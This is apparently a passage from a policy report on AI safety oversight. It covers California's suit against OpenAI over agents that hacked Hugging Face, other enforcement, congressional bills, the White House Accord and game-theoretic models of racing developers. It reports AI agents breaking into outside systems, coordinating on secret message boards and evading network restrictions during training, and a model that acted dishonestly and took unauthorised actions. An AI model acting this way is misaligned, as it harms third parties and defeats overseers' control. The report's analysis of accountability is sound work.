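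The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, California's frontier AI law. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case because its incident-reporting duty did not clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the plaintiff has to show a misleading statement or an unfair practice, with no minimum number of victims. SB 53 could still play an indirect part, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

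The choice of law may also matter to employees. Under California's general whistleblower statute, an engineer with evidence that her company misled the public about its tests could report a possible breach of the Unfair Competition Law even if she was not a "covered employee" under SB 53.

KPBS reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. This may be the most important allegation for whistleblowers. If the judge finds it relevant, the state could use discovery to demand internal messages about how the company treated people who raised concerns. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

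### What California wants and how OpenAI answers

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says California wants a court order that would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

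The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company valued at more than $850 billion. If a court instead counted each user who relied on a misleading statement, a million such users would bring the total to $5 billion. Profits may also be hard to calculate, since OpenAI never sold the research prototype that caused most of the harm. The order on testing would probably matter more than the money unless the court counted violations by user.

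OpenAI's public defence is that the state has singled it out for an industry-wide problem. Other companies' failures would not excuse a misleading statement, but they could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable in July, when no developer had much experience of agents attacking outsiders.

Much of the case may depend on whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. The company called the incident "unprecedented", while the state calls it "entirely foreseeable". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. Such general warnings are weak evidence that the company expected this attack. The early signs that an OpenAI team noticed in late May support the state's argument better.

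OpenAI could also argue that it has to switch off safeguards in some tests to find out how dangerous a model is. KQED reports that OpenAI did so in July to measure the models' hacking ability accurately. This is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't excuse a poorly isolated test environment, and a court could require better isolation without forbidding such tests.

The parties also disagree about how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, the company claims to have learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control. OpenAI says in its published account that a security alert led it to the agents. The company's messages, if obtained in discovery, could settle this quickly. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks the lawsuit's two main benefits could be "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened" and an order for better safeguards.

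### New York and the Federal Trade Commission

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential online portal. A summary for employers on Mondaq, a site for articles by law firms, lists the laws her office could use:

- the SHIELD Act, a New York law that requires reasonable data security
- the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which the office could seek civil remedies for hacking
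- its broad general authority over violations of law
- the RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027

James invites reports of "unsafe" conduct, but her office can sue only if the conduct violated a law. Until January, the engineer's report about a week of testing might give the office little basis for a lawsuit. The portal has no publicly known results yet.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* cites a senior official as saying the agency wants to uncover potential dangers to consumers. The inquiry covers the whole industry, so OpenAI cannot say the FTC has singled it out. An employee who helps the FTC is also harder to identify when several companies are answering questions. But Myrow warns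 that such inquiries can take years, and this one has led to no public findings so far.

Federal prosecutors could in theory use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes hacking a crime. But they would generally have to prove that somebody intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

### Florida's lawsuit

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, alleging that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicide and misled users about its reliability. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten claims: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two each for negligence and product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. According to PPC Land (2026), Florida wants damages, a court order, the company's profits from the alleged misconduct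 and up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure.

Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, alleging that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. California's complaint does not name him as a defendant. If a court made Altman pay for a decision to release a model, other chief executives might think harder before overruling a safety team.

In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. The state's account of Altman's conduct relies partly on a New Yorker article based on interviews with more than 100 people. A disclosure to a journalist can therefore reach a court even if the source never contacts an agency. But Florida would need a witness or a document to prove what executives knew, because a quotation in a magazine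 is weaker evidence than either.

The product liability claims depend less on such evidence because, under strict liability, a company can be responsible for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The state would first have to persuade the court that ChatGPT is legally a product, which OpenAI will probably dispute.

On 12 June, New York's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena on behalf of 42 state attorneys general, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). The subpoena covers advertising, health data, children and models' tendency to flatter users. By November, at least eight states were suing the company over harm from its chatbot.

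### The European AI Office

The AI Office has powers that fit frontier models more closely. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which includes the office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for answering a request for information incompletely, which would be useful against the kind of response California complains about. The Commission can impose these fines without suing first, although the company may challenge them in court.

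| Authority | Legal basis | Stage | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Lawsuit since 16 November | OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control, no ruling |
| New York | Data security and hacking laws, general powers, RAISE Act from January | Collecting reports | None known |
| FTC | Federal consumer protection law | Industry-wide inquiry | No public findings |
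| Florida | Deceptive practices, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and nuisance | Lawsuit since 1 June | No ruling known |
| European AI Office | AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August | Too early to judge |

Of these authorities, the AI Office could probably make the most use of the engineer's report about a week of testing, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. Officials in California or Florida would first want to know what the company had told the public about its tests. If the company had published a statement that testing was thorough, she should send them that statement along with the schedule.

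## How legislatures and the White House respond

On 17 September 2024, four former insiders told a Senate subcommittee how AI companies handle safety. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who had signed the Right to Warn letter, testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, Margaret Mitchell, who had worked at Google, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

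The hearing gave Saunders's claim a large audience, but the senators could not order OpenAI to fix anything. Eight months after the hearing, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, co-sponsored Chuck Grassley's AI whistleblower bill. In September 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the hearing, introduced a bill for federal testing of advanced AI. Both men had been working on AI rules since 2023, so the hearing may have added little to their plans. Neither bill has become law.

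### What a legislature can do

A legislature can respond to a disclosure by drawing attention to it, formally demanding evidence, or changing the law. Congress can draw attention to one far more easily than it can change the law.

| Step | Who can take it | What it can force |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing |
| Hearing with invited witnesses | A committee or subcommittee chair | Nothing, though refusing to appear looks bad |
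| Subpoena | Usually a committee chair or a majority of the committee | Documents or testimony, if Congress can enforce it |
| Law | Both chambers and the president | Whatever the law requires |

The majority party chairs the committees, so minority members can write letters but can rarely issue a subpoena. If a company defies a subpoena, the House or Senate can go to court or ask the Justice Department to prosecute. A lawsuit takes time, and prosecution depends on an administration that may not want to help. A subpoena can also help a willing witness, who can tell her employer that she had to testify.

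A bill normally has to pass the committee responsible for its subject, then the full chamber, then the other chamber. Solender (2026) points out in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. The president can veto a bill that both chambers pass, and any bill that hasn't passed when a two-year Congress ends has to start again.

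### The week after the resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Over the following week, lawmakers' most prominent demands were for their own leaders to hold votes on bills. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their testing bill, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

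The House left that day anyway and was not due back until after the November election. Summers and McDaniel (2026) explain in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that Republicans wanted to campaign and avoid some awkward votes on other subjects. In the Senate, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that the Republican leader, John Thune, supported. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that the talks had stalled.

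Asking for a vote was reasonable because several bills already existed, but only an investigation could have tested Coxon's claims about executives' private fears.

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI companies should pay for damage their agents cause. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also wanted criminal charges for companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards. By November he and the Democrat Chris Murphy had proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act, which Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists among bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Such a law could also lead to disclosures, because a victim like Hugging Face could sue and demand the developer's internal records.

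### One senator can stop a fast bill

A senator can ask the Senate to skip most of its procedure and pass a bill at once by unanimous consent. The bill passes unless another senator objects. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties objecting to block bills in the last week before the election recess.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, put forward his AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to install a shutdown mechanism that the companies would control. Kennedy thought it was the only idea that could pass soon. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election.

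Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he said Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause more delay.

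Paul had a fair point about scope. If a hospital's prescription software runs on a frontier model, shutting down the model could disable the software too. That is a reason to write the bill carefully, for example by requiring developers to warn hospitals or keep an older model available. Senators would normally settle such details in committee, but unanimous consent skips that stage. Legislators also don't need to be experts before they act. McDaniel compares AI with medicines, which Congress regulates by setting goals and leaving the pharmacology to specialists.

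Two weeks later, a Republican objection also stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. Two of Warner's other bills passed, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax authority (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill that would protect AI employees who report dangers or breaches of federal law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he sought unanimous consent and that the bill was still pending on 5 November, but does not identify who or what stopped it. One objection is enough to block unanimous consent, so the failure is little evidence of how many senators oppose the bill.

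The ordinary route has been no quicker. Senator Chuck Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but Congress's record of the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that the Senate referred his bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 15 May 2025, the day he introduced it. That committee handles employment law, and its chairman, Bill Cassidy, therefore had more control over the bill than Grassley did. Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill.

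The Senate can pass a bill quickly when no senator wants to be seen objecting. In January 2026 it unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which addresses sexual exploitation using AI, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of people without their consent on a huge scale. The bill still needed to pass the House (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Grok scandal had identifiable victims and a harm everyone could recognise, but warnings about frontier models mostly concern harm that hasn't happened yet, which makes an objection much easier to defend.

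### The FRONTIER Act and the fight over state law

The most developed federal proposal began as a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. As one bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena reports that the two lawmakers split it up to avoid this, and that in July the House Science Committee cleared the parts assigned to it. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

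Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety rules, which would bind frontier developers, separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and was still waiting for a hearing in September. Obernolte hoped to get one in November, before a vote on a combined package in December. The pieces that had already moved through committee were mainly about subjects such as research.

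The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to independent review. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that a new Commerce Department official could license the reviewers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's work if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring note that this power would extend to models used only inside the company. State laws currently give outsiders very little control over internal use.

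The main dispute is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For three years, the original proposal would suspend state laws on how companies build AI models, but it would leave general consumer protection and civil rights laws in place. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Supporters want one set of rules, which companies would find simpler than three different deadlines for reporting incidents. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state law if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

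In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. The rewritten bill would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

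If Congress set a five-day deadline for reporting incidents, the rewritten bill would let Illinois keep its 72-hour deadline but would replace California's 15-day deadline with the federal one. The original bill would probably suspend all the state deadlines for three years, leaving the federal deadline as the strictest in force.

California's and New York's general whistleblower laws would still protect employees who reported a breach of the FRONTIER Act's new federal duties. SB 53's extra protection for reports of catastrophic dangers might not survive, depending on how courts read the act's override of state law. Congress could avoid this problem by passing Grassley's bill at the same time, since it would protect reports of federal violations, including breaches of the new duties.

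President Trump has also tried to limit state laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge AI laws they considered "onerous" and to consider withholding some grants from states that had them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reply of Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, that "an executive order can't block states". He was largely right, because a president can tell agencies to sue a state or withhold money from it but cannot repeal its laws.

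### The White House Accord

A president can act much faster than Congress where existing law gives him the power. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the controls by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. That month, Trump also asked developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners.

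Trump took the voluntary approach again after the September resignations. On 15 September, Johnson said that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. Two weeks later, the leaders signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Four chief executives signed it: Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman.

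The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company training and deploying frontier models promises to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure the models do not hack other systems
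2. give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
4. appoint an independent board committee to oversee this work and receive the reports

The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

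Trump called the accord "morally binding". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger. A state attorney general might also argue that the company had deceived the public by breaking its promises, though the promises are vague enough to make this difficult.

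The third promise is weaker than it looks because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If the engineer's company required only a week of testing in its own procedure, an auditor could find that the controls had worked as intended even though the safety team had wanted longer. The auditor's reports go to the board committee. The commitments include no promise to publish them and no protection for employees who tell the auditor that something is wrong.

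Some of the promised outside work may already be under way. Anthropic gave METR's staff wider access in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Both arrangements could satisfy the third promise if the evaluators examine the company's controls and not only its models. No completed audit under the accord is publicly known, but the accord sets no deadline, so none of the companies is late.

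### The case for letting companies police themselves

Johnson argues that companies can slow down voluntarily, and that a government moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Trump says the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and he has called the warnings of an AI takeover a hoax. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, rejects the word "hoax" but told Roll Call that regulation should begin with the industry, which could work out what it needs before Congress put some of it into law.

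This view has some merit. The companies know the most about their own systems, and the accord took two weeks, while the whistleblower bill has not passed after more than eighteen months. Rules written in 2024 would probably not have covered agents that coordinate on secret message boards. The June export controls also support Trump's claim that he can stop a dangerous model under existing law.

The power to stop a model is of little use if officials don't know the model is dangerous, and companies hold much of that information. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord relies heavily on managers listening to such warnings.

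Hawley objects to the companies' influence over the rules. He opposes letting them write their own regulations or exempting them from competition law so that they can cooperate. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Musk described the new arrangement as "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies grading only their own. It probably is better, but a company may review a competitor leniently in the hope of getting a lenient review in return.

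Even the signatories disagree about how much the accord achieves. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei's description seems more accurate. The accord would be more useful if each company published the name of its auditor, the questions the auditor could examine and a date for the first report. The companies could do this without an act of Congress.

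Lau and colleagues reported that in July the administration was also weighing a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. A body with similar powers could set standards and discipline companies that broke them, which the accord cannot do.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will chair the committees and be able to issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Senator Ed Markey joked that they would issue a great many. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, among other subjects.

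This is likely to be the biggest immediate change for whistleblowers. An employee's letter to a Democratic member could now lead to a formal demand for the test schedule she describes, even if no bill passes. A committee could also ask OpenAI about the incidents that California says it never disclosed publicly, or ask the accord's signatories whether their audits have begun. So far Democrats have only announced plans, and some of their effort will go to data centres, chip exports and Nvidia.

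House members disagree about who should investigate. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a special House committee on AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled one out in October. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. A special committee could follow a case across several subjects and gather staff who understand AI, but it might not have the power to advance a bill. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, plans to assess AI incidents quickly for Congress. The caucus is informal and cannot issue subpoenas, so it would depend on what companies and their employees chose to share.

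Binding law will still be hard to pass. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and Grassley's whistleblower bill if they have not passed by then. If every Senate Democrat supported a bill, it would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so with everyone voting it would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. The whistleblower bill has sponsors from both parties and requires no tests or audits from developers, so it may have a better chance than a broad safety law.

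### The states as a second route

State legislatures may move first. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and took over the attorney general's office in five states, including Iowa. Iowa's current attorney general led the August letter to OpenAI, and his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The attorney general must also begin publishing an annual summary of whistleblower reports from covered employees, with the details anonymised and combined. The department's recommendations would take effect only if the legislature passed an amendment and the governor signed it.

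The required review also leaves out the definition of a critical safety incident, the part of SB 53 that made it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack. California lawmakers could fix the definition without waiting for Congress by adding break-ins and escapes from test environments to the events developers must report. If Congress then passed the original FRONTIER Act, that law might suspend the amendment for three years, but Trahan's rewritten version would let California keep it as long as it was stricter than the federal rule.

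## How competition between developers and between countries favours speed

Executives at AI companies worry about their rivals much as Mike Johnson worries about China. A developer that spends an extra month testing a model gives its rivals a month to catch up, so it may cut testing even if its leaders would prefer a slower race.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then ends safely with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

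A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, but finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its expected payoff is then:

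- about s − d if it cuts its safety and wins
- s × (1 − e) if it lets the leader win

The follower therefore cuts its safety when s − d > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > d / e. To stay ahead, the leader chooses

s = d / e

or complete safety if d / e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6, and the probability falls to 40%.

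Both teams could do better in the second case. If the follower let the leader proceed with complete safety, the leader would get 1 instead of 0.6 and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.3. But once the leader had slowed down, the follower could cut its own safety to just under 0.7, win the race and get almost 0.7. A promise to hold back is therefore worth little unless the leader can check it or somebody can enforce it.

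### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams with more information can be more dangerous. They assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. A higher µ means skill matters more in the race and risk-taking matters less. The table shows the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated with their formulas.

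| Maximum capability and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In a race between two teams, a team that knows nothing about either side's capabilities has an even chance of winning, and a small cut in safety improves that chance only slightly. If it learns that it is just behind, it knows a small cut would win the race, and the leader has to cut its own safety in response.

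The last row of the table is an exception in which public information is safer than private information. A weak team that knows only its own capability may take risks in the hope that its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public and enmity is low, the leader can often see that its lead is large enough for it to be careful.

The result matters for whistleblowing because a disclosure can reveal either how capable a developer's models are or how weak its safeguards are. Axios's November report that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful models than their public ones might make competitors hurry. If an engineer reveals that her safety team got a week instead of a month, that could discourage developers from cutting corners on safety.

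The model has no regulators or customers. To add them, suppose a team that wins with weak safeguards expects a penalty worth F from fines, lawsuits or lost business. The follower's payoff from cutting its safety falls to s − d − F, so the leader can choose s = (d + F) / e. With d = 0.3, e = 1 and F = 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the probability of disaster falls from 70% to 50%.

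Disclosing that a developer skipped safety tests works as a check only if someone outside the race acts on it. Otherwise, competitors may conclude that they can skip the tests too. Many disclosures also reveal a model's capabilities along with its safety problems. In Astra's system card, OpenAI disclosed that the model was hard to monitor and described how good it was at hacking.

### What changes when companies can respond to each other

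Armstrong and colleagues call their model simplified. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once and a single winner takes everything, while real developers sell competing products and revise their plans every few months. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every company equally. In practice, the company that caused a disaster might suffer far more than its rivals, which would give it an extra reason to be careful.

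*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each speed up or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the danger grows as the more advanced company gets further ahead of that research. When the danger is low, the companies race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one company could gain by changing its plan alone, and the companies can settle into moving at the speed of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

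Suppose that racing would raise both companies' profits by 10% a year and that safety research advances at half their top speed. If both slow down to match the pace of safety research, their profits grow by 5% a year with no risk of disaster. Both therefore do better at the slower pace if racing carries more than about a 5% chance of disaster each year. They may still race if each expects the other to.

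In this model, secrecy about capabilities makes things worse. A company that can hide its internal AI models for some time can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, which makes breaking the truce more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their teams choose only once and have no truce to protect. The later model seems closer to the situation of today's developers, which watch each other constantly, although a sudden leak about a rival's breakthrough could still have the effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

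Learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes two competing companies, neither of which can restart once it has stopped. If news of a stop travels very slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Faster news can remove that outcome, but it can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which competitors do not slow down even when the disaster they might all suffer is enormous. If a company expects a rival to take the same risk anyway, holding back will not spare it the disaster. A researcher who warns that AI could kill everyone may therefore persuade a chief executive of the danger without changing what the company does next.

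### Signs of pressure on developers

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers days to examine its latest models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. SecureBio also had less time with GPT-6.2 Astra than the EU's Code of Practice recommends.

Short testing periods fit the race model but are weak evidence for it, because automation saves time and a small update may need less testing than a new model. The July letter signed by more than 1,100 employees is more direct evidence. It described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

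The share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could add to the pressure. A company about to sell shares has more to lose if a competitor releases a better model that month, which amounts to higher enmity (e). If e rose from 0.5 to 0.8 with a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to about 0.38. A serious accident just before the sale would also be very expensive, so executives might become more careful about visible failures but less careful about risks that investors cannot see.

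### Clauses about competitors

Some developers' safety frameworks take competition into account. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has changed the level of risk, and judge that reducing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these conditions may change.

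Google DeepMind wrote in the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's rules on "marginal" risk, which compare its models with those of other developers, rest on a similar idea.

The reason for such clauses is sensible. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a weapon, a company protects nobody by refusing the same request. But problems arise when every company reasons this way. Suppose five developers each release a model with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall chance is almost 10%, but each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would lower that chance by less than 2 percentage points.

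A company also needs to know what its competitors are doing before it can apply such a clause fairly. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that it increasingly made important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A company in that position could relax its own tests because of a rumour that a rival had skipped its tests. A public announcement of the kind OpenAI promises would at least let the rival correct the rumour if it was false.

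### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that competition does not always outweigh safety concerns. The company planned to launch the model in October 2026 but dropped the release on 28 September, the day before its developer conference. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI had expected to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

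OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model acted dishonestly and took unauthorised actions. These problems came with greater persistence, which made the model less likely to give up on a difficult task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes used external tools even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off.

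OpenAI gave up less by this decision than it may seem. It had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it already had a new model to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. It also kept working on the shelved model. OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to wait, because an agent that misleads customers about its work is a bad product. The race model leaves out these commercial reasons because it treats all safety as lost speed.

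Earlier that month, OpenAI made a more expensive decision when it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools, while it added precautions. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the halt came after an agent in training got around network restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot on 20 September. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The agent was not running on GPT-6.1 Astra.

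OpenAI says this pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it gave no figure. A company that cared only about staying ahead would probably not have stopped its best models after an incident with no known victim. But OpenAI's leaders were also under pressure to be careful that month, because California had opened an investigation and many of the company's researchers were calling for a slowdown. The pause is therefore good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a delay while its rivals carry on, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have done so if nobody had been watching.

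### Four executives call for a slower pace

Several chief executives had said for some time they would slow down if others did. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement.

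On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) published a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to help build its successors, and he thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the agents that broke into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

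Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models show these problems, so he expects an extra year or two of study to reduce the danger greatly. He does not propose to stop training. His plan has three parts:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
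2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
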